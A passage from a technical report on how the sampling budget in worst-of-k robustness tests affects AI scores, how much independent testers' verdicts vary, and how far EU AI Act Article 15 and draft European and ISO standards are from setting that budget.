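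Neither language study shows how far the score would eventually fall. Engstrom and colleagues' search of rotations and shifts gives a better idea, because it covered all 775 combinations in their grid. The standard ImageNet classifier scored 31.42% on the worst of these and 47.83% on the worst of ten random draws, so ten draws missed at least 16.4 points of the fall.

Of the images that passed ten random draws, at least 34% failed somewhere on the grid. We would expect this if many images fail on only a few combinations. If the classifier is wrong on eight of the 775 combinations for an image, ten random draws will miss all eight about 90% of the time. With a pass mark of 40%, the classifier would be certified after ten draws but rejected after the full search.

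This comparison has only two points, so it shows how much further accuracy falls after ten samples but not how quickly. A tester who doubled the number of samples from ten to twenty might have seen a modest drop and concluded that the score was settling. The classifier is from 2017, and the result may not carry over to newer image models or to text. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which the testers searched a complete list, so it is the only direct evidence of how much a small random sample can miss.

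### Repeated answers to one unchanged prompt

Two recent studies report worst-of-k scores without perturbing the input. They ask a language model the same question k times, with randomness in its word choice, and count the question as solved only if every answer is right. The formula for the curve is the same, with p now the chance that one answer is wrong.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give more detailed results in *CARM*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model released in 2026, to solve mathematics problems, and compared several versions of the training that differed in the rule for discarding some of the model's own practice answers. They then collected 16 answers to each of 90 problems from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The table gives the percentage solved for four versions, averaged over the three years and rounded to one decimal place.

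| Training version | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null (discards nothing) | 70.4 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| TRM | 74.0 | 66.5 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.0 |
| GeoMean | 74.0 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| CARM | 77.5 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |

Each version loses between 24 and 26 points from k = 1 to k = 16. The CARM version loses 6.5, 6.6, 6.4 and 5.4 points at successive doublings of k, so its decline is nearly linear in log k. Each doubling removes between 8% and 10% of the remaining score.

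TRM and GeoMean have almost the same average score (k = 1), with a gap of 0.07 points before rounding. At k = 4, their worst-of-k scores differ by about 2 points, which is a small gap on 90 problems.

The slight slowing at k = 16 is probably an artefact of the method. Zhang and colleagues had 16 answers per problem and drew k of them at random with replacement, so a problem with c right answers scores (c/16)^k. A problem with 15 right answers therefore scores 0.36 at k = 16, although the model got one answer wrong. Counting only problems with all 16 answers right would give the same overall score or a lower one. The curve can never fall below the share of such problems, even if the model would fail some of them in a longer test.

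Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure captures repeatability, not robustness to adversarial perturbations or to a change in the type of input. The results are still relevant to a perturbation test, because they show how far a score can fall when the input never changes. If a tester rewords the prompt and also lets the language model pick its words at random, some of the fall comes from that randomness, which alone could account for up to 25 points on these problems. The ReCode tests avoid most of this randomness. A tester who can't could run each original input k times as a control and compare the resulting curve with the one for perturbed inputs.

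The other study, *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), has results for 8, 16 and 32 answers per question. Chen, Li and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family (2024) on mathematics, once with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and once with their own variant, LESS. The results caption does not name the set of problems.

| Model and training | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | Share lost from 8 to 32 |
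|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LESS | 18.2 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 20.6 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LESS | 24.3 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 12.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LESS | 13.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 17% |

In all six cases, the scores keep falling as the number of answers increases to 32, even though the evaluation used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and 0.1 is close to always picking the most probable word.

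The measured benefit of the new training also depends on the budget. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage of LESS over GRPO grows from 3.7 points at k = 8 to 7.8 points at k = 32, the figure Chen and colleagues highlight. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it shrinks from 7.4 points at k = 8 to 6.1 points at k = 32, so a larger budget does not always increase the advantage.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how worst-of-k accuracy over perturbations changes with k on a current model. The newest system with a published curve is Qwen3.5-9B, but that curve comes from repeated answers to unchanged prompts.

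A better model should fail on a smaller share of perturbations, so its worst-case accuracy probably falls more slowly as samples are added. If it fails a tenth as often on every input, 100 perturbations should produce roughly the fall that an older model showed on ten. A sample size that exposed a 2023 chatbot's weaknesses may therefore be too small for its successors, and a flat curve at k = 10 would be weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. We don't know whether failure probabilities have shrunk evenly across inputs. If newer models have eliminated most failures on easy inputs but still fail often on a few others, their curves would drop early and then stay flat.

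### The measured falls side by side

In the last column of the table below, a curve counts as levelling off if the share of the score lost at each doubling of the budget clearly shrinks towards zero within the range tested.

| Study | System | What varies between draws | Budget range | Size of the fall | Does it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-chat | Wording of the request | 1 to 11 | 29.2 to 9.4 (win rate) | No, it loses 27–29% per doubling |
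| Wang and colleagues | CodeGen-16B-mono | Edits to coding tasks | 1 to 10 per type of change | Plotted, with no table of values | The researchers report that it starts to |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Standard ImageNet classifier | Rotation and shift of the image | 10 random draws, then a grid of 775 | 47.8% to 31.4% | Unknown between the two points; the grid score is final for that grid |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, four training versions | Nothing (repeated answers) | 1 to 16 | 24 to 26 points | No, apart from a slight slowing that the resampling may cause |
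| Chen and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models, two training methods each | Nothing (repeated answers) | 8 to 32 | 2.3 to 7.2 points | Clearly in one case of six (Qwen2.5-Math-7B with LESS) |

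## Do testers who draw the same number of samples reach the same verdict?

Testers who draw the same number of samples often reach different verdicts, at least on systems near the pass mark. Suppose two laboratories test the same system under a rule that fixes both the pass mark and the number of samples. Each laboratory draws different perturbations, and with a thousand test inputs this chance variation typically moves the score by less than a point. The laboratories will probably also make, filter and grade the perturbations differently, which can move the score by several points. Adding test inputs reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of differences in procedure.

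### Disagreement by chance

Two testers use the same n test inputs and the same perturbation sampler, but each draws their own k perturbations of each input. An input with failure probability p passes with probability q = (1 − p)^k. Its result is 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, so the result has variance q(1 − q). If the draws for different inputs are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of q(1 − q) over all inputs, divided by n².

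An input adds to this variance only if its result is uncertain. In System A, the invented system from earlier, 70% of inputs never fail and the rest fail on 1%, 10% or 50% of perturbations. With 1,000 inputs and k = 30, the 200 inputs with p = 0.01 each pass with probability 0.74 and contribute 38.5 to the sum. The 80 inputs with p = 0.1 contribute only 3.2, because nearly all of them fail. The remaining 720 contribute almost nothing. The sum is 41.8, so the standard deviation is about 0.65 percentage points.

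System A's expected score at k = 30 is 85.1%. It needs 850 passing inputs to reach the 85% pass mark, and a normal approximation puts its chance of getting them at about 61%. Two honest testers therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.61 × 0.39, or about 48%. This is close to the maximum of 50%, which would occur if each verdict were a coin toss.

| k | Expected score | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of passing | Chance that two testers disagree |
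|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.60 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 25 | 86.1% | 0.63 | 97% | 6% |
| 30 | 85.1% | 0.65 | 61% | 48% |
| 35 | 84.3% | 0.66 | 15% | 26% |
| 40 | 83.5% | 0.67 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 0.68 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The standard deviation hardly changes with k, but the chance of disagreement changes a great deal because it depends on how far the expected score is from the pass mark. Testers disagree more than 5% of the time only when that distance is less than about 1.3 points. Most systems will be further away, so chance will rarely affect their verdicts. But manufacturers tend to stop improving a product once it seems likely to pass, so a regulator should expect more borderline cases than in a random mix of systems.

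Increasing the number of inputs to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points, but two testers still disagree about 37% of the time because System A's expected score is only 0.13 points above the threshold.

If each tester also collects fresh test inputs from the same large pool, one may get more fragile inputs than the other. The variance of each score becomes S(1 − S)/n, where S is the expected score, and the standard deviation rises from 0.65 to about 1.1 points. At k = 30 this makes little difference because the testers already disagreed nearly half the time. At k = 25 it raises the chance of disagreement from 6% to about 24%.

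### A different sampler at the same budget

All of this assumes that both testers use the same sampler. If their samplers differ, testers who each report "worst of 30" are measuring different quantities, because a result from random perturbations applies only to the distribution that produced them. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), for example, calculates the probability that random noise leaves an image classifier's answer unchanged, and its guarantee covers only noise that follows a stated distribution.

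If a second tester's sampler is slightly gentler, so that System A's 200 inputs with p = 0.01 fail on only 0.5% of its perturbations, the expected score at k = 30 rises from 85.1% to 87.5%. If the sampler is slightly harsher and those inputs fail on 2% of perturbations, it falls to 81.2%. These shifts are about four and six standard deviations, so the tester with the gentler sampler almost always passes the system and the one with the harsher sampler almost always fails it. Doubling a small p has about the same effect as doubling k, so the harsher sampler at k = 30 gives about the same expected score as the original sampler would if it drew 60 perturbations of each of those inputs.

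Average robustness would give almost no warning. It is 98.1% with the gentle sampler, 98.0% with the original and 97.8% with the harsh one.

Real samplers differ far more than this. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in average accuracy, in per cent, under the most damaging perturbation in each group.

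| Model | Word-level edits (typos, spacing) | Padding (added quotes, blank lines) | Added context (personas, emotional phrases) | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

A tester who samples paraphrases would find Claude Opus 4.5 almost unaffected, while one who samples typos would find a drop 17 times as large. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy because the model standardises the wording. A single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

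The evidence is mixed. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of different test settings and found that choices such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect. It concludes that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. That may be right for comparing models on average performance, but it offers a certifier little reassurance. A 0.2-point change in average robustness would look minor in any such analysis, yet it takes 3.9 points off System A's worst-of-30 score.

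Two testers can unintentionally use different samplers. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software library of text perturbations, points out that each research group tends to write its own version of the same perturbations, and that small differences between versions make published robustness numbers hard to compare. The order of the edits also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

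The gap is wider when the rule requires only "robustness". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two studies of AI systems that detect disease in medical images. One used six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. The other trained the system on one set of chest X-rays and tested it on another set with a different distribution. Both count as robustness tests, but a budget of k draws has no meaning in the second.

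### Strength, filters and duplicates

Two testers who agree on the type of perturbation still have to agree on its strength. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens (word fragments). They then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home and whether each needed a visit. From the lightest to the heaviest paraphrasing, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on the other. Flipped answers aren't always wrong, but if failures rise in the same way, moving from light to heavy paraphrasing would lower worst-case accuracy about as much as more than doubling the number of samples.

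Specifying a perturbation strength in a protocol is easier than achieving it. Yang and colleagues gave a model up to 50 attempts to make each paraphrase change a target percentage of the tokens, to within half a percentage point. The model succeeded in 97.5% of cases when the target was 5% or less, but in only 22% when it was above 20%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) instead defines strength in increasing levels, for example by adding more irrelevant text to the prompt at each level. Testers can reproduce these levels more easily than a target percentage.

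The filter for changed meaning matters just as much, and testers apply different standards. Tran asked a language model whether each perturbed text still meant the same as the original, and for word-level edits the answer was yes in 74% of cases. Romanou and colleagues asked instead whether the edit preserved the correct answer and the information needed to reach it, and the answer was yes in 99.8% of cases across all their perturbations. The two sets of edits overlap heavily, since both include typos, split words and deleted stop words. A filter based on Tran's question would reject many perturbations that one based on Romanou's would keep.

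Leaving the altered questions in can substantially lower a system's score. Suppose 1% of perturbations change the correct answer, spread evenly over inputs, and the tester marks the system wrong each time. Every input then has an extra 1% chance of failing on each draw, and System A's expected score at k = 30 falls from 85.1% to about 63%. For *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), annotators checked for this kind of error in 210 cases where a perturbation had apparently made a reading-comprehension model fail. In 14% of them, people could no longer find the correct answer either.

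A protocol also has to specify what happens to rejected perturbations. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which tests factual questions with sampled paraphrases, counts a failure only if a judge finds the paraphrase equivalent to the original and the answer is wrong. Under that rule, a paraphrase that changes the meaning uses up a draw but can never count as a failure. If a filter rejects 26% of 30 draws and the tester does not replace them, about 22 remain, and System A's expected score rises to 86.8%. A tester who replaced every rejected draw would get an expected score of 85.1%, yet both testers would report k = 30.

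Testers who draw the same number of samples can also reach different verdicts if they handle duplicates differently. A sampler that misspells each word with probability 0.1 leaves a five-word question unchanged 59% of the time, so thirty draws contain only about twelve real perturbations. If one tester keeps the unchanged copies and another redraws until the text differs, the system is about 2.4 times as likely to fail on each of the second tester's samples.

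Some samplers also produce nothing for certain inputs. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the paraphrasing model refused to reword 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because they contained explicit language. That is too few to change most scores, but the missing questions are not a random selection, and a test of a content moderation system might be missing many more.

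Finally, testers may disagree about whether the unperturbed input counts. If a tester adds the original to the thirty draws, and it is no easier for the system than the perturbations, the test in effect has 31 draws. System A's expected score then falls to 84.95%, just below the pass mark, and its chance of passing falls from 61% to about 50%.

### The system's settings and the grader

Both laboratories have to run the system at the same temperature, since random word choice alone can lower a worst-of-k score. To measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and ten to each edited version. When the edit only removed references to the patient's gender, the two sets of answers differed no more than repeated answers to the same prompt would. But on one of the three triage questions, Llama 3.1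 8B's twenty answers were not all the same in 78 of 100 cases. For the larger 70B model, this happened in at most 19 cases on any question.

Wording affects the answers in addition to the model's randomness. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 of them the edited prompts changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the change was no larger than a plain paraphrase of similar size would cause. A tester who controls only the temperature will miss the effect of wording.

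In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, on the third joint exercise of the international network of government AI safety institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one agent's average score on a set of hacking puzzles fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Another agent was less sensitive to temperature, probably because its settings already excluded unlikely words. When the two agents attempted 79 puzzles repeatedly, they solved 49% and 57% of them on some attempts but not others, so they solved at most 51% and 43% on every attempt. Seah and colleagues conclude that ten attempts reduced the uncertainty in the average success rate little more than five did. That conclusion holds for the average but not for worst-of-k accuracy.

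Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 policy topics, and ran the same setup five times at temperature zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once.

The grader also makes errors. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers at random, the arithmetic is the same as for altered questions, and System A's score again falls to about 63%. If it always rejects the same answers, for instance numbers written with a comma, the score falls by about one point at most. Random grading errors therefore lower a worst-of-k score much more than consistent ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) re-scored four safety benchmarks with a second judge model, and all nine of its main findings held,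 but those findings are patterns across 53 models. Such patterns can hold even when individual scores change enough to move one product across a pass mark.

Two testers also can't always be sure they are testing the same system. Yorke accessed GPT-4o through a general name, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, and did the repeat runs five months after the original experiment. Any difference between the two could come from the settings or from a change in the model. Hardware can matter too. Yang and colleagues ran the 70B model at reduced numerical precision to fit it on a single graphics processor, which a laboratory with more equipment would not have needed to do.

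### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725, a series of international standards on the accuracy of measurements, separates the two kinds of disagreement. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out its basic model, in which each result is the sum of a general mean, a component for the laboratory and a random error. The variance of the random error is the repeatability variance. The variance of the laboratory component is the between-laboratory variance, and adding the two gives the reproducibility variance. (Some manufacturing studies, known as Gauge R&R, use "reproducibility" for the between-laboratory part alone, so a protocol should say which definition it follows.)

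Suppose three laboratories test System A at k = 30, using the original, gentler and harsher samplers respectively. Their expected scores are 85.1%, 87.5% and 81.2%. The standard deviation between laboratories is about 3.2 points, and the repeatability standard deviation is about 0.64 points. Because variances add, the reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of 3.2² + 0.64², or about 3.2 points. Ten times as many test inputs would cut the repeatability standard deviation to 0.2 points but barely change the reproducibility standard deviation.

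Other fields measure agreement between testers by sending the same samples to many laboratories. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018) compares 14 laboratories that measured how porous materials, such as acoustic foams, stiffen and damp vibration. It applies the ISO formulas and Mandel's test, which uses two statistics to identify laboratories that differ from the others and laboratories whose own results are unusually inconsistent. The test can also show that the laboratories fall into two groups because they used different techniques. Robustness tests might show a similar split between laboratories that sample typos and laboratories that sample paraphrases.

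### When several teams ran the same test

No group of laboratories appears to have published a comparison of worst-of-k results on the same system. The closest evidence is a set of joint exercises by the network of AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and no later published ones.

The first exercise is the most useful here because several teams ran the same test separately. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without perturbations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

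The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and in how long the model could write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's figure became 96.2%. Before that, with a pass mark of 94%, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in London and Washington, although the model, the questions and the prompting method were the same. The stated margins of error for the British and American results were only 0.6 and 0.5 points, so a team could not have inferred from its own margin that another team's result might differ by 6 points.

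This test measured ordinary accuracy, and the same fault could lower the score more in a worst-of-k test. If it affected answers at random, it would remove about 6.5% of correct answers on each draw, and only about 13% of inputs that would otherwise pass would still pass after 30 draws. If it affected the same questions every time, the loss would stay at 6 or 7%.

On a second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable reading questions, the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts. The UK measured a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5, and the US, which had spent extra time on its prompt, 82.7. The teams had made different but reasonable choices about how much help to give the model, and those choices moved the score by more than 9 points.

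The later exercises are less helpful on this question because the institutes mostly divided the work. In the third, Singapore ran the tests for fraud and leaked information, other institutes checked the answers in their own languages, and France and Korea ran variations. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members ran the cybersecurity tests. This covers more languages and risks, but it doesn't show whether two institutes would get the same score.

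Yorke's study has a single tester, but it shows how much the effect of a fixed threshold can change with the procedure that produces the scores. It applied eight versions of a GPT-4o setup to the same questions. The versions differed in prompt and output format. Some left out the worked examples, some asked for reasoning first, one named the historical period and one asked for free text. A simulated review rule sent every label with a score below 0.99 to a human. The rule flagged 0.9% of labels under one version and 41.0% under another, although accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3% across the versions.

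Part of that range comes from how Yorke extracted the score, which is the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one position in its output. When the model reasons before it answers, that position may come before the final answer, so the score may not describe the answer. This weakens the result as evidence about confidence in language models. The result is almost as strong a warning to regulators, because a rule that specified only "flag anything below 0.99" would have allowed all eight versions.

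Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities or rely on low-validity measurements.

### Sharing the perturbations

If testers disagree because they draw different perturbations, one remedy is to have them all use the same ones. The three ways to do this differ in who can see the perturbations before the test.

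The simplest way to get testers to the same verdict is a shared seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Two testers with the same code and the same seed get the same perturbations. Tran ran 63 rule-based perturbations 20 times with each of five seeds, and each seed gave identical output every time. The method does not extend to paraphrases written by a language model, and Tran excludes 16 such perturbations from the guarantee. If the seed is published, the manufacturer knows exactly which perturbations to expect. If the manufacturer chooses the seed, it can try many and keep the best. At k = 40, System A passes with only about 1.5% of seeds, but a manufacturer that tries fifty has roughly an even chance of finding one that passes. An authority can prevent both problems by drawing the seed after the manufacturer has submitted the system.

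Alternatively, an official body can generate the perturbations once, check them and publish the file. This fixes the type, strength, filter and handling of duplicates for every tester. The set can include paraphrases, because people can remove the ones that change the meaning, as Cao and colleagues did for RobustAlpacaEval. However, a manufacturer can overfit by training the system on the published perturbations until it passes all of them, and its failure probability on new perturbations may hardly change. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, ranks the belief that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the most consequential unchecked assumption in that literature, because new attacks routinely defeat systems that had passed the old ones. Accidental perturbations such as typos change more slowly than attacks, so a fixed set of typos should stay useful for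 longer, but only if nobody trains on it.

A secret set held by one body avoids that problem for as long as it stays secret. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to predict whether a language model's answers are robust, has both public and private test sets and runs every submission on the organisers' own isolated machines. Certification would need something similar, because if the authority sent its questions to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer could record them and the set would no longer be secret after its first use. To run the system itself, the authority would need the hardware and a working copy from the manufacturer, which many developers of large models would resist handing over.

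The more serious objection is that nobody else can check the result. In the GSM8K exercise, the three institutes recognized Singapore's 89.9% as an outlier only because they had all run the same questions and shared their logs. A single body with a secret set would have reported 89.9%, and the manufacturer could not have found the fault.

All three remedies make testers agree without making the verdict more accurate. A shared seed or set is still one random draw, and at k = 30 System A has a 39% chance of failing on it. Every tester would then fail the system, partly by chance. Only more inputs or a margin around the pass mark can reduce this effect of chance.

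| Remedy | Disagreement it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared seed | Luck of the draw, for rule-based perturbations | Does not cover model-written paraphrases; predictable if published early |
| Frozen public set | Luck of the draw and differences between samplers and filters | Manufacturers can train on it |
| Secret set held by one body | The same, as only one body tests | Needs access to the system; outsiders cannot check the result |

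The best arrangement probably combines them. The authority would publish the sampler's code and settings, draw the seed once the system is submitted, and publish the perturbations and all the answers after the verdict so that other laboratories could repeat the test. Manufacturers could practise on as many perturbations as they liked, which would improve the system on the whole distribution rather than on one list. For paraphrases, the authority could write a large pool in advance, keep it private, and release only the part it had used. Testers could still differ in grading, prompts or the version of the system, so the protocol has to specify those in writing.

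### What a test protocol must state

A protocol that lets two laboratories reach the same verdict needs at least the following:

- The test inputs, how many there are, and whether every tester uses the same ones or collects fresh ones.
- The sampling budget, whether it applies to each type of perturbation or to all types together, and whether the unperturbed input counts.
- The sampler's code and version, the strength of each perturbation, and the order in which it applies them.
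- For paraphrases written by a language model, the model, its version, the instructions and temperature, and whether it writes them one at a time or all in one reply.
- The test for changed meaning, who or what applies it, and whether the tester replaces rejected perturbations.
- The treatment of duplicates, unchanged copies and inputs for which the sampler produces nothing.
- The seed or the stored set, who chooses it, and when the manufacturer gets to see it.
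- The exact version of the system, its numerical precision, and its prompt, temperature, limit on answer length and tools.
- The grader, the rule for extracting an answer, the treatment of unreadable answers, and the grader's error rate against human judgement.
- The pass mark and how to round the score. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent would let 845 passes out of 1,000 count as 85%, and would raise System A's chance of passing at k = 30 from 61% to about 85%.
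- The repeatability and reproducibility standard deviations, and how the authority measured them.
- The records to keep, including every perturbation, every raw answer and every grade. Yorke lost the raw outputs of the original experiment when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them, and could analyse only eight of its 17 configurations.

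## Do current laws and standards say how many samples to draw?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the December 2025 draft of an international standard on statistical robustness testing sets the number of perturbations to sample in a robustness test. The European standard that could set one exists only as a project that began in August 2026. For now, a company that puts an AI system on the market and offers worst-of-k accuracy as evidence of compliance chooses k itself.

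### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. High-risk uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit decisions. Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, as *Lost in Vagueness* points out.

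A provider of the hypothetical System A could therefore report either its average robustness of 98% or its worst-of-1,000 accuracy of 70%, and Article 15 does not specify which figure must reach an appropriate level.

The article's second paragraph directs the European Commission to work with stakeholders to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. An official benchmark could set k, along with the test inputs and the perturbation sampler. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, offer their legal analysis partly as input to that work. But according to *Lost in Vagueness*, the Act does not specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should build and maintain it.

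### How a standard gets legal force

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but if a system complies with one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity.

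This makes an incomplete standard riskier than no standard. If a cited standard set a pass mark of 85% for worst-of-k accuracy but let the provider choose k, System A would pass at k = 10 and fail at k = 100. A provider that chose 10 would be presumed to comply, and an authority that thought 10 too few would have to prove that the system was not robust enough.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. The first standard cited was EN 18286:2026, on the quality management systems that providers must run. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC are two of the three European standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the AI standards. The Commission then cited the standard in an implementing decision, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates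 to 14 October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that providers who follow the standard get a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The standard gives no such presumption for Article 15. A company could have a fully compliant quality management system and still have no official guidance on how to test robustness.

### The new deadlines

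The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The standards weren't ready, so the EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal published on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The legal update Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates:

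- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as employment, education, biometrics and border management.
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that act as safety components in products already under EU product law.

Systems already in service before these dates are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system that enters service in the autumn of 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 15, whatever value of k the standard eventually sets.

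### Where the robustness standard is

Until recently, a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. It was the second part of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia gives 6 January 2026 as the deadline for comments on it. JTC 21 has since divided the series differently. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded standards project, lists accuracy as Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, lists robustness as Part 5.

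| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published, and cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, though DIN still gives the old title "Accuracy and robustness" | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Abstract available |
| EN 18229-5 (planned number) | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
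| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft |

DIN listed no draft of Part 5 in late August 2026, so there was no text to check for a sample size. DIN sells the January 2027 draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", which could mislead a buyer because the abstract describes requirements and guidance for transparency.

The abstract of the earlier joint draft mentions "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to AI systems in every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular domains. Such a document seems unlikely to set one number of samples, k, for all systems, though it could require providers to state theirs.

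According to StandICT.eu, the separate cybersecurity draft covers adversarial examples. A tester who draws thirty random typos is therefore probably testing robustness, while one who uses the system's answers to search for the worst typo is probably testing cybersecurity. Both would report the share of inputs the system got right under every typo tried. Unless the two standards agree on how to count tries, the same system could have two worst-case scores that can't be compared.

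It is uncertain whether Part 5 will be ready by December 2027. The joint draft took about eight months from the start of the project, in May 2025, to the close of comments. At that pace, comments on Part 5 would close around April 2027, leaving the committee eight months to revise and publish the standard and get it through the Commission's review. That is possible, since the quality management standard went from announcement to citation in eleven weeks. But the committee has missed the original April 2025 deadline for the whole set of standards by well over a year.

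Outsiders have trouble following this work. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the matter with the Commission. If k appears in Part 5, people who want to check a certificate may have to buy the standard to learn its value.

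Some national authorities offer guidance until the harmonised standards arrive. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, publishes a provisional robustness guide that is not legally binding, so any number of samples it gave would be a recommendation that a provider could depart from. The guide also names prEN 18229-2 as a particularly important reference for robustness, but that reference is already out of date because the series has been reorganised.

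### The international draft on statistical methods

An international standard is further along. In December 2025, ISO (2025) circulated ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, as a Draft International Standard. ISO sends out such drafts for comment, so the final text may differ. The standard would create a presumption of conformity in the EU only if the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission then cited it.

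The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this is a demand for true worst-case accuracy or something stricter. The tests in the draft are more modest. First, the organisation describes where the system will operate and which perturbations it must withstand, including their type, variability and intensity. It then sets a threshold, justifies it in writing, and measures the system against it. Three of the draft's measures end in a verdict:

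- The performance drop is the difference between the system's score under expected conditions and its score under unexpected ones.
- The failure rate is the percentage of test instances that fail a particular robustness test, such as swapping neighbouring letters and checking whether the output changes.
- The violation probability is the estimated chance that the system breaks a robustness property. The threshold for it is called the critical probability.

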